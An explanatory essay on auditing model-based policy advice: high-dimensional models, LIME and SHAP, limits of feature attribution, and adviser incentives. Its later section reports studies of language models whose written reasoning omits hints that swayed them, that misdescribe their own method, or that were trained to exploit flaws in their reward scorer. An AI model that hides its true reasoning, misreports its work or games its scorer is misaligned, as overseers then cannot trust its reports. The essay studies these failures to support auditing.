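# Auditing AI policy recommendations that depend on very many inputs

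## Model-driven policy advice and what a reviewer has to check

Governments use computer models to help decide how much water farmers may draw from a river, whether to close schools in an epidemic, which tax returns to audit and when to evacuate a coast. The model calculates a result from data and assumptions, and somebody turns that result into a proposed action, called the recommendation. The adviser is the person, firm, agency or AI system that runs the model and presents the recommendation. An input is any number, text or setting that the result can depend on, including the model's own adjustable parameters.

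Suppose a consultancy recommends that a water ministry cut irrigation allowances by a fifth, based on a model that has several hundred inputs and took years to build. Nobody at the ministry can run the model, so the ministry gives two hydrologists and a statistician from outside three weeks to judge whether to trust the recommendation. These reviewers did not build the model. They may receive the code and the data, or they may get only black-box access, which lets them submit inputs and see outputs but does not let them see the code, the weights (the numbers a machine-learning model has learned) or the training data.

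### From data to recommendation

The model is only one step in a process that runs from data to inputs, model, output, decision rule and recommendation. An error at any step can leave the minister with a faulty recommendation that looks sound.

The data here are rainfall records, crop maps and meter readings. They can be wrong, out of date or from a different valley, and often they do not exist at the scale the model needs. Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, point out that modellers in hydrology, epidemiology and climate science often make models more detailed without having data fine enough to train or test them. Where a measurement is missing, somebody supplies a value from judgement or the literature. An irrigation efficiency of 0.6 then looks the same in the input file whether it comes from a thousand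 metered fields or from a guess.

The code can contain mistakes, and even correct code can use poorly chosen equations. To estimate irrigation demand, a modeller first needs the evapotranspiration of a reference crop, roughly the water that a standard field of grass or alfalfa loses to the air. Puy and colleagues count about 50 equations for this quantity, with no agreement on which works best. Two of the most popular can give results that differ by a factor of two or more. A consultancy that picks one without mentioning the other has determined much of the answer before entering any data.

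A model's output carries the uncertainty of everything that feeds into it, and that uncertainty tends to grow when modellers feed one model's output into another. Puy and colleagues tracked this in a model of a leaking nuclear waste store, which traces radioactive material from the waste into a buffer, then the ground, then drinking water. The uncertainty rose at every stage, most of all between the buffer and the ground. US rules usually limit the dose that people finally receive, but the model cannot predict that dose well enough to support a limit. Puy and colleagues concluded that regulators should instead limit the radioactivity that leaves the buffer.

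A decision rule then turns the output into an action. The consultancy's rule might be to cut allowances if projected withdrawals exceed the river's safe yield in more than one year in ten. Choosing that threshold means weighing risk to the river against lost income for farmers, a judgment that hydrology alone can't settle. A reader who sees only the recommendation will not know that it depends on this judgment.

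The last step is the written recommendation, which drops caveats and leaves out options that nobody ran through the model. Much depends on how well the people involved in the process can explain their reasoning to each other. In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), Strandburg describes such a division of labour, in which some people set the goals, others turn the goals into decision criteria, and others apply the criteria to individual cases. Strandburg argues that when the criteria are built into a machine-learning model that humans cannot follow, data scientists and subject experts find it harder to coordinate, and it becomes harder to tell whether the criteria will suit unusual cases or new situations.

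### Three kinds of model

Advisers now work with simulations, with statistical or machine-learning predictors, and with language models. Each gives a reviewer something different to hold on to.

A simulation uses named inputs to compute what would happen under stated rules. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026), a paper on language models that work with simulators, includes an epidemic simulation whose inputs include the transmission rate, the contact rate and the speed of recovery. The paper ranks the inputs by how much a change in each one moves the peak infection rate. The transmission rate ranks first, with more than twice the score of the contact rate. Changing the simulation's rules also affects its predictions. If people meet through a network of contacts instead of mixing uniformly, the predicted peak rises by 14.9 per cent and deaths rise by 8,855. If immunity fades after 180 days instead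 of being permanent, the peak rises by 22.3 per cent and deaths by 15,240. An epidemiologist can have an opinion on how long immunity lasts without having seen the code.

Predictors learn patterns from past cases. They can have millions of parameters, and no expert can say whether any single one is right. Strandburg lists pretrial detention, child welfare and tax auditing among the decisions for which agencies have used or considered predictors. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, and in 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of the blended forecasts its specialists consult, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). A reviewer can examine a predictor's record of past predictions, if there is one, rather than its individual parameters.

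Language models take in text and produce text, including recommendations. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used one to compare ways of reducing harms from AI in the media. They started from short stories about a harm, such as political manipulation, and from a list of possible measures that members of the public had suggested. A language model rewrote each story as if a chosen set of measures were in force. A model that they had aligned with public ratings then scored how severe and how widespread the harm was before and after. The total score for a set of measures was

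F = αM − βC + γD,

where M is the reduction in harm, C is the cost and D is public support, and the analyst chooses the weights α, β and γ. With equal weights the method picked only a few cheap and popular measures. With most of the weight on harm it picked a long and varied list. M also stands for harm as people perceive it in a story, which Barnett and colleagues distinguish from actual harm.

Policy staff also use language models in looser ways. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) lists four tasks: collecting information, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting policy. The text reads fluently whether or not it is correct, and it can cite sources that do not exist, as some reports delivered to governments have. A language model also chooses each word or part of a word at random, according to probabilities,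 so the same input can produce different outputs, and a reviewer who tests the model once sees only one of them.

### Why the number of inputs matters

A model is high-dimensional when it has so many inputs that nobody can try all their combinations. Even thirty yes-or-no inputs give 2³⁰ combinations, or 1,073,741,824, which would take 34 years to run at one per second. Barnett and colleagues had 31 possible measures against political manipulation, which gave just over two billion possible sets. They searched with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the better-scoring sets, and settled for several good answers because finding the best one would have taken too much computation.

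In a simulation with 940 inputs, about the size of Imperial College London's epidemic model CovidSim, it is feasible to test the inputs one by one. But those tests can miss interactions between inputs. For example, a vaccination rate that hardly matters while immunity lasts may matter a great deal once immunity fades. There are 441,330 pairs of inputs (940 × 939 / 2), and testing them at one minute per pair would take ten months of continuous computing. The roughly 138 million triples would take 262 years at the same speed. Trying every combination of just a high and a low value for each input would take 2⁹⁴⁰ runs, a number with 283 digits.

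*Mind the hubris* (2022), a paper on overcomplicated models, uses geometry to describe the same growth. If the range of each input is one side of a box, two inputs make a square, and the largest circle that fits inside covers 79 per cent of it. With ten inputs, the largest ball that fits inside fills about 0.25 per cent of the box. Nearly all the rest lies towards the edges and corners, where several inputs take extreme values together. Detailed models are also slow to run, so modellers often do not have time to explore that space.

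Review is not always hopeless, because most inputs usually matter very little. The effective dimension of a model is, roughly, the number of inputs and interactions that account for nearly all the variation in its output. Puy and colleagues give it an exact meaning. Let every uncertain input vary over its plausible range and measure the variance of the output. Then divide the variance into shares: one for each input acting alone, one for each pair acting jointly, one for each triple, and so on. With three inputs,

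S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₂₃ + S₁₂₃ = 1.

The reviewer can calculate two numbers from these shares. The first is the number of inputs whose total share, alone and in all their interactions, exceeds 5 per cent. The second is the number of inputs in the largest interaction that must be included for the shares to add up to 99 per cent. If single inputs and pairs are enough to reach that total, the second number is 2. In most models the first number is far smaller than the total number of inputs, and the second is smaller still. If only six of the 940 inputs matter, the reviewer has 15 pairs to examine and 64 high-low combinations to try.

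Finding the influential inputs takes many model runs, and a model with few inputs can still be complicated. The nuclear waste model has only ten uncertain inputs, six of them influential by the final stage, yet single inputs, pairs and triples together explain less than 99 per cent of the variation in its output. Puy and colleagues also generated more than two million artificial models and found that extra inputs and interactions tend to make the output more uncertain. A ministry that pays for a more detailed model may therefore get a less precise answer.

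*Epistemic Compression* (2026) uses "effective dimension" more loosely, to mean the number of causes that drive outcomes in a field. It estimates this number from lists that experts already use, which have 12 variables for how ill an intensive-care patient is and five to eight for credit risk. A reviewer can use such a list to make a first guess at how many inputs ought to matter, but not to find out how many the adviser's model responds to.

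### What a full review would answer

For the water ministry, a complete review would have to settle five questions.

1. Are the inputs right? The reviewers need to know where each influential value came from, how uncertain it is and whether it fits this river.
2. Does the code do what the adviser claims? A correct equation in the documentation is no evidence of a correct equation in the program.
3. Is the explanation faithful? An explanation is a simpler description of the model's behaviour for someone who cannot follow the model itself. It is faithful if it matches what the model does, however convincing or unconvincing it sounds.
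4. Does the conclusion survive reasonable changes? If another respectable evapotranspiration equation turns a cut of a fifth into no cut at all, the ministry should hear about it.
5. Which value judgements does the recommendation contain? The one-in-ten threshold is an example, and so are the weights α, β and γ.

A good answer to some of these questions is little evidence of a good answer to the others. Puy and colleagues found much more uncertainty in the irrigation model when they treated the choice of equation as uncertain than when they fixed either of the two popular equations. Reviewers could confirm every input and every line of code for one equation and still miss that extra uncertainty.

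Banks have worked with a similar list for years. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, describes SR 11-7, US guidance on the risks of financial models. Validation under SR 11-7 covers a model's conceptual soundness, assumptions, data, robustness and limitations. Models should also face "effective challenge", which means criticism from independent people with the skill to find faults and enough influence to get them fixed. The ministry's three outsiders may have the skill, but they have three weeks and no say over what the consultancy does next.

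### Why a policy is harder to check than a forecast or a proof

People can have good reason to rely on a model they do not understand. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), by Meszaros, the meteorologist Michael Lowry says that AI models can seem like a "black box" and that forecasters do not know why the models get a forecast right or wrong. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced in August that the leading model was open source, so secrecy is not the cause for that model at least. Forecasters still rely on it because they can check its forecasts against what each storm does.

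Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, through September 6 of the 2026 season, DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific better than any other publicly available model in the comparison. Its five-day track forecasts beat the National Hurricane Center's official ones by as much as 30 per cent. It predicted storm strength as well as the official forecast did, but one of the Center's own blends of models did better. eNCA reported that a paper published in *Nature* in August found the model's three-day forecasts to be as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models.

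In October, conventional models first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. Meszaros writes that DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there, near Destin. By October 16, Lowry (2026) was discussing a comparison of the AI models in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*. Isaias was the year's only Atlantic hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so that ocean provided little evidence. But the Center updates its forecast every six hours, so a week-long storm produces 28 forecasts to score, though these are far from 28 independent tests.

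Scoring also exposes faults that nobody could find by inspecting millions of weights. An AI model from the European weather centre had forecast storm strength less accurately than simple historical averages. Its developers noticed and introduced a correction in August, which cut the error by two-thirds in tests on the 2025 season, Lowry reports.

Formal proofs are checked differently. The author, human or machine, writes every step in a language that a computer can parse, and a program confirms that each step follows from the rules, regardless of how the author found the proof. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one people care about, but that only requires reading the statement and its definitions.

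The water ministry has neither kind of test. It will cut allowances only once, and river levels and farm incomes will respond slowly while crop prices and the weather also change. Even if the river recovers, nobody can observe what would have happened without the cut. Farmers who lose their allowance may drill wells, so the policy can change the system being modelled, whereas a forecast does not change a hurricane. The consultancy can check parts of the model by comparing predicted river flows with gauge readings. It can check the predicted effect of the cut only if the ministry tries the cut in some districts and not others.

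Hurricane forecasting has the same problem once its forecasts become advice. Lowry explains that the Center gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts from swinging back and forth every six hours, because officials have to rely on them to order large evacuations. Track errors measure the lost accuracy in nautical miles, but not whether the steadier forecasts led to better evacuations.

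## What explanation tools tell a reviewer and what they leave out

Since the water ministry cannot score the consultancy's advice against outcomes, its reviewers will want to know why the model produced it. They will usually get a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for one output. A bar chart might show that low rainfall contributed most to the predicted shortage in one district, followed by crop type and canal leakage. The chart is normally a local explanation, meant to hold only for cases close to the given one. Some tools can draw it with only black-box access, which will appeal to three outside reviewers with three weeks to work. How much they learn depends on how the tool calculates the shares and on what they need to decide.

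### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

A complicated model may behave almost linearly over a small enough range of inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used this idea in *Why Should I Trust You?* to build LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a tool that can explain how a model classified a piece of text.

1. List the words in the text.
2. Make several thousand copies, each with a random selection of the words removed.
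3. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is.
5. Pick a small number of words that predict the outputs well, and fit a weighted linear regression to them.

The regression coefficients are the attribution. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016. Explaining a prediction of an image network took about ten minutes.

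LIME can quickly expose a bad model even when its test score is high. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94 per cent of held-out posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

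The analyst has to choose σ, the number of words and what "removing" an input means, and these choices affect the explanation. If the model is sharply nonlinear even close to the case, no straight line will describe it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest telling the user how well the line fits. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) takes a more formal approach, pairing a short linear explanation with a measure of the rare cases where it fails. This is an improvement, but those rare cases may be the ones a ministry most needs to know about.

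### SHAP: sharing the credit among inputs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, a method that divides the difference between a model's output for one case and its average output among the inputs. It does this using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

Let d be the number of inputs, and let v(S) be the output one would expect knowing only the values of the inputs in the set S. The share of input i is

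φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds once the inputs in S are known. The first is a probability: if somebody reveals the inputs one at a time in random order, it is the chance that exactly the members of S come before i. So φᵢ is the average contribution of input i over all possible orders.

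Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the inputs' shares account for the whole output, an absent input gets no credit, and an input never loses credit when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before.

Those properties still leave a lot undetermined. For example, a reviewer could have two models with two inputs each and explain the case where both inputs are 1, using 0 as the baseline for an unknown input.

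| Inputs set to 1 | Output of x₁ × x₂ | Output of (x₁ + x₂) / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In the product model, x₁ adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its share is 0.5. In the averaging model, it adds 0.5 either way, so its share is also 0.5. By symmetry, x₂ gets 0.5 in both models. But setting x₁ to 0 drops the product model's output to 0 and the averaging model's to 0.5.

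Suppose x₁ is a pump, x₂ is a canal and the output is the water that reaches a farm. In the first model the farm needs both to get any water, and in the second each supplies half. An official considering closing the canal gets the same chart from both models, but closing it would cut off all the farm's water in the first model and half in the second.

The formula also takes a lot of computation. It needs the value of v for up to 2^d sets of inputs, so each extra input can double the work. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) relies on the result that computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard in the worst case, which means it is at least as hard as any problem in a class of counting problems for which nobody has a fast general method. The worst case does not always apply. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) finds that the difficulty depends heavily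 on the version of SHAP, the type of model and the distribution of the inputs.

In practice the software approximates. One approach draws random orders and averages what each input adds. Another, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted regression much as LIME does, but with weights of

(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Lundberg and Lee prove that these weights make the regression return the Shapley values. For some kinds of model there are shortcuts. In a linear model with independent inputs, the share of an input is just its coefficient times its distance from its average.

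Every version has to fill in values for the inputs it treats as unknown. Kernel SHAP usually draws these values as if they were independent of the known inputs. It may therefore run a water model on a district with heavy rain and completely dry soil, and part of the explanation will then reflect how the model behaves in conditions that never occur.

A chart with one bar per input also doesn't show joint effects separately. An extension called n-Shapley values adds terms for pairs, triples and so on up to groups of n inputs. On a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman describes a talk in which Ulrike von Luxburg presented a result that this explanation recovers the model once n is at least the number of inputs in the model's largest interaction. A reviewer could read a chart of these values if single inputs and pairs account for nearly all of the model's behavior. A deep network with many interacting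 inputs would need an enormous number of terms, and standard SHAP averages over all of them. Hullman objects that the guarantees hold in simple settings, where people hardly need an explanation.

Partial dependence plots show how the average output changes with one input, rather than dividing credit among inputs. The analyst moves that input across its range and leaves the others as they are in each recorded case. Opposite effects can cancel in the average. If extra irrigation raises yields by 10 on sandy soil and lowers them by 10 on waterlogged soil, and the two soils are equally common, the plot is flat. Individual conditional expectation plots draw a separate line for each case, so they would show the split unless there were too many lines to read. Hansen (2023), in *Model-agnostic auditing a lost cause?*, examines both plots as tools for fairness audits and doubts that an audit restricted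 to black-box tools is valid when the stakes are high and the parties have conflicting interests.

### What an attribution cannot establish

The pump and canal were a made-up example, and one might hope that real models are kinder. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that nobody can count on this. They treat the reviewer as running a test. The reviewer looks at an attribution and has to say which of two behaviours the model has near the case, for example whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. The test's sensitivity is its chance of detecting the behaviour when it is there, and its specificity is its chance of not raising a false alarm. A coin flip achieves

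specificity = 1 − sensitivity.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of reading attributions from SHAP or the related method Integrated Gradients can guarantee anything better than this.

The proof works because these methods also take account of the model's behaviour far from the case. For any behaviour near the case and any attribution value, someone can build a model that has both by keeping the behaviour near the case fixed and changing it elsewhere. A positive share therefore does not mean that raising the input raises the output, and a share of zero does not mean that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made the second inference, taking near-zero Shapley values to show which eligibility criteria had no effect on the results.

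The theorem concerns guarantees across a whole class of flexible models, such as neural networks. It does not apply to linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset and 20 test cases per network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. LIME and simple gradients, which examine the model's behavior near the case being explained, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

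Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a much simpler method, changing the input and running the model again. Suppose the reviewers want to know whether a 5 per cent change in any of ten inputs can move the output by more than 1 per cent, and they know the output never changes faster than the inputs do. About 20,000 runs would detect a real effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. That takes under six hours at one second per run, but two weeks at one minute per run, which is most of the time the ministry has allowed. The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of inputs the reviewers want to change together.

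### When the tools disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one explanation tool on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the tools disagree.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six tools on four datasets. On a neural network that predicts a defendant's risk score from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of tools ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on credit data with twenty inputs. It was severe on news articles, where most pairs of tools put fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. When the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting charts and asked how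 they would choose, 86 per cent of the answers were either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite tool, or an admission that they did not know.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the tools often calculate different things, so some of this disagreement is to be expected. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while SHAP compares the case with a baseline. The paper advises checking that two tools explain the same output, divide the inputs in the same way and treat missing inputs alike before interpreting a disagreement between them. This is good advice, but the reviewer still has to work out which quantity matters for the decision.

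Differences between explanation tools can change what an official remembers from a chart. In a credit-risk system studied in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs but ordered those eight differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.43. LIME ranked owning a home outright first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. The paper warns against averaging the two rankings, because the result depends on how the analyst scales the numbers and doesn't reflect a consensus.

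Small decisions about data preparation can also change an explanation. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, kept the classifier fixed and replaced exact ages with age bands. The predicted class changed in no more than 5.8 per cent of cases. But in 45 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the set-up, the SHAP share for age changed by a large amount while the prediction stayed the same. The order of the inputs hardly changed, so it is safer here for a reviewer to rely on the ranking alone than on the SHAP shares.

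Rankings can also change when the adviser retrains the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that SHAP gives different attributions for different kinds of model that make the same predictions. Even one kind of model can give different rankings if its inputs are correlated. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that a ranking of correlated inputs cannot match each trained model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties all at once. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio carry nearly the same information. Some training runs will produce a model that relies mainly on income, and others an equally accurate model that relies mainly on the ratio. To match both models, a ranking has to change between them unless it calls the two inputs tied.

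Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer and surveyed 77 public datasets, finding unstable attributions in 68 per cent of them. They propose training at least 25 models, averaging the SHAP values and reporting ties where the order is unclear, which brings the rate of reversals below 1 per cent. A reviewer needs the training data and enough computing time to do this. If the ministry's reviewers have only one finished model and a chart, they might tell the minister that rainfall matters more than soil moisture, even though another random seed would have reversed the order.

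### Explaining Models: what a perfect summary would be worth

Suppose reviewers could avoid all these problems and get an explanation calculated without error from the complete model. In *Explaining Models*, Yang, Yoder and Zentefis (2025) find that how much it would improve a decision depends almost entirely on whether the decision maker cares about the average outcome or the worst one.

Yang and colleagues consider a true model f that turns inputs x, such as a district's rainfall and crops, into outputs y, such as the gain from a programme. The model can be any bounded function, however jagged. The decision maker can understand only a simple family of models, such as straight lines or polynomials of a fixed degree, each described by a finite list of coefficients. An explainer maps f to a member of that family and must meet two conditions. It leaves already simple models unchanged, and it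 is linear, so the explanation of a mixture of two models is the same mixture of their explanations. Yang and colleagues count ordinary least squares, LIME and SHAP as explainers of this kind. Many true models share any one explanation, and the decision maker wants an action that holds up under all of them.

The errors of a least-squares fit with a constant term average to zero, so the simple model has exactly the same average output as the true model, f. Payoffs are separable if, for a fixed action, a given output is worth the same whatever the inputs. In that case, the average payoff depends on the model only through its average output. A decision maker who cares about the average payoff can then treat the explanation as literally true and do as well as someone who understands f completely.

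Consider a programme that gains 10 in 99 per cent of districts and loses 500 in the remaining 1 per cent. Its average effect is

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9,

which supports adoption if only the total matters. A programme that gains 4.9 in every district has the same average. A minister who receives only that number cannot tell the two apart and does not learn that anyone is harmed, let alone who.

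A more detailed explanation can still leave out large losses in a few districts. Suppose rainfall is spread evenly from the driest district to the wettest, and the harmed districts are the driest 1 per cent. A least-squares line for the programme's effect then runs from about −10 at the dry end to about 20 at the wet end. The line still averages 4.9 and suggests that dry districts do somewhat worse, but it doesn't show that some of them lose 500.

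#### Sampling error

The good result for averages holds only if the explainer uses the same distribution of inputs that determines the payoff. A random survey of 50 districts cannot reproduce the average over all districts, which is 4.9. The survey has a 60 per cent chance of missing every harmed district, which gives an average of 10. If it includes one harmed district, the average is −0.2 and the recommendation reverses.

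Yang and colleagues prove a stronger result. For any limit on how far the sample may differ from the true distribution, there is a sampling error within that limit that makes the explanation worthless as a guarantee. Suppose the sample gives 1 per cent of its weight to a kind of district that hardly exists, and an effect is −99 in that kind of district and +1 everywhere else. The effect averages zero in the sample, since 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0, but about 1 in reality. If a million times this effect is added to the true model, or subtracted from it, the sample average stays the same while the real average shifts by about a million. The theorem shows only that such errors exist, so it does not make every survey useless. Effects of that size are absurd, but ruling them out takes knowledge that the regression does not contain.

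An adviser can run a computer model on as many cases as time allows, so sampling error is less of a problem than in a survey. The adviser still has to know which conditions the policy will face.

#### The worst case

Yang and colleagues prove that explanations do not help a decision maker who judges an action by its worst outcome. An explanation is a finite list of numbers, but the model could go wrong at infinitely many input values. At all but finitely many of these values, for any possible output, some model produces that output and still has the same explanation. Adding coefficients does not help, because even a polynomial of degree 1,000 has only finitely many.

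The same failure affects someone who cares about averages but does not know the distribution of inputs. If the plausible distributions vary in more independent ways than the simple models do, the explanation guarantees nothing. A ministry planning for several possible climates could be in this position.

These are severe results, and they depend on assumptions that a reviewer can try to change.

The most useful assumption to challenge is that f could be any function. Yang and colleagues themselves say that explanation can still work if theory rules out some models. If agronomists can show that the programme's effect never falls as rainfall rises, and that nothing else affects it, the driest district is the worst case and reviewers can check it directly. A credible limit on how fast the effect changes between similar districts would also help.

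The theorem also assumes linearity, so it does not cover statements like "The worst loss is 500, in these districts", because taking a minimum is not a linear operation. Such a statement is short and clear, and it is what the cautious minister needs, but finding the minimum in a model with hundreds of inputs may take a very long search. LIME's selection of a few inputs is not linear either, so the theorem does not strictly cover the standard version of LIME.

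If payoffs are not separable, even the good result for averages can fail. Suppose the ministry counts losses in poor districts three times, and the harmed districts are all poor. The programme's value becomes 9.9 − 15 = −5.1, so an explanation of the unweighted effect will wrongly favour the programme. The adviser can fix this by explaining the weighted effect instead, if the ministry has stated the weights.

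Yang and colleagues also suggest that an adviser who understands the model could recommend the best action instead of explaining the model. This works if the adviser shares the decision maker's aims, but it doesn't help a reviewer, who has to find out whether the recommendation is right. In their setting, the model is also the real relationship between inputs and payoffs. The consultancy has only a model of a river, and if that model is wrong, even a perfect explanation of it will give the ministry the wrong average.

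### Whether explanations help people catch wrong advice

Experiments on whether explanations help actual readers have mostly been discouraging. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) tabulates 29 tasks from earlier studies in which people made decisions with an AI system's advice and an explanation. In 21 of the tasks, including pretrial detention, lending and several on reoffending, the explanations did not produce complementary performance, where the person and the system together beat either one alone. The team did beat both in the other eight, but in three of those people did just as well when they saw only the advice and a confidence score, which leaves five successes.

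In all five, the explanation let people check the answer. A quotation from a trusted source can settle a factual question, and a highlighted path shows whether a maze has a way out, but a chart of which inputs drove a prediction of reoffending does not let anyone confirm that the person will reoffend. Several of the studies that Fok and Weld review found that explanations made people more willing to accept advice, including wrong advice. Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to decisions on single cases. They exclude auditing and debugging, which concern how a model behaves in general, so their argument does not count against using LIME to discover that a classifier depends on the word "Posting".

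Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) are more hopeful in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of doing the task themselves or accepting the answer. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation was about as much work as the task, so people had little reason to read it. They ran five studies with 731 participants, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that sometimes gave wrong answers. On easy mazes, people who saw an explanation accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw only the answer. On hard mazes, explanations reduced this overreliance, and explanations that were easier to read reduced it more. A larger reward for accuracy also reduced it.

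Hullman objects to the usual measure of overreliance, which counts every acceptance of wrong advice as a mistake. Someone may sensibly accept advice that is more likely to be right than their own guess, even if it turns out to be wrong. The objection is weaker for a maze, where anyone willing to trace the path can find the answer, than for a forecast of reoffending. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes a measure that suits both tasks. The measure treats the explanation as a signal that a decision maker receives along with the inputs and the prediction, and scores it by the expected value of the resulting decisions.

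Reviewers can check only a small part of a water policy the way they would check a path through a maze. If the explanation for one district links the assumed irrigation efficiency to the meter readings behind it, a hydrologist can check the assumption against those records. If it lists the ten districts with the largest predicted losses, local officials can say whether those losses look plausible. Reviewers would probably catch more errors with either kind of explanation than with a bar chart, and no one would need to understand the whole model.

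### Explanations in words, and a look inside

The adviser sometimes uses a language model to turn another model's attributions into prose, which can be easier to read than any chart. The credit-risk system in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* does this, but its language model receives only the top four inputs, although eight are needed to account for 80 per cent of the attribution. An earlier draft of the paper gave the top five inputs' share as almost 75 per cent, but the correct figure was 67.4 per cent.

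A language model that makes a recommendation can also write out its reasoning, and a reviewer may take this for a record of how the model reached its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length was not a sign that an explanation was complete.

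Much stronger models have replaced both of these, and the percentages may not apply to the newer ones. The method still works, and it needs only black-box access. The ministry's reviewers could tell the model in passing that the minister prefers a one-fifth cut, then check whether the recommendation changes and whether the stated reasoning mentions the minister's preference. They would need to repeat the test many times because the output varies from run to run, and it would detect only the influences they thought to test.

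Researchers with access to a model's weights can try to trace the computation behind an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how internal components of Claude 3.5 Haiku affected one another as it produced answers. When asked to add 36 and 59, the model worked out the rough size of the sum along one path and its last digit along another. But when asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one. In a harder problem where the user had suggested an answer, the tracing showed that the model worked backwards from the suggestion to choose its intermediate steps. A reviewer would want to know if a policy recommendation had been produced this way. However, the method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and those prompts were short compared with a policy brief.

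Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, came closer to a real review. They trained a model with a hidden aim, to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data and found the aim, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and did not. The successful teams combined internal analysis with searches of the training data and tests of behaviour, so the experiment does not show how much the internal analysis contributed. A consultancy that uses a commercial language model over the internet usually has neither the weights nor the training data, so it could not give them to the ministry's reviewers.

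## What the adviser knows that the reviewer cannot see

The consultancy knows which evapotranspiration equation it first tried in its water model, which runs it left out of the report and what it hopes to sell the ministry next year. No explanation tool will reveal these things. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (the ministry) hands a task to an agent (the consultancy) who knows more about the task and wants somewhat different things. The ministry wants a policy that suits the river and the farmers. The consultancy may want that too, but it also wants to get paid, look competent and win the next contract.

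An adviser can pursue its own aims without falsifying anything. It chooses the model, including every equation on which experts disagree, and which runs to report. It also chooses how to explain the results, including settings such as LIME's neighbourhood or SHAP's baseline that can change what the chart shows. Suppose the consultancy also installs water meters, which ministries tend to buy when they ration water. If it settles five debatable points in ways that each make the projected shortage 5 per cent worse, the projected shortage grows by 1.05⁵ − 1, or 28 per cent. A reviewer who examined any one of the five choices would find a respectable reason for it.

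Complexity hides some of this from everyone, since even the people who trained a model can't follow a few million weights. The adviser chooses to hide other things, such as its code or its rejected runs. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) call this deliberate opacity in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, and they think people exaggerate how much complexity prevents disclosure. An adviser with an unreadable neural network can still tell a reviewer what data went into it, what its builders trained it to predict and how often it has been wrong.

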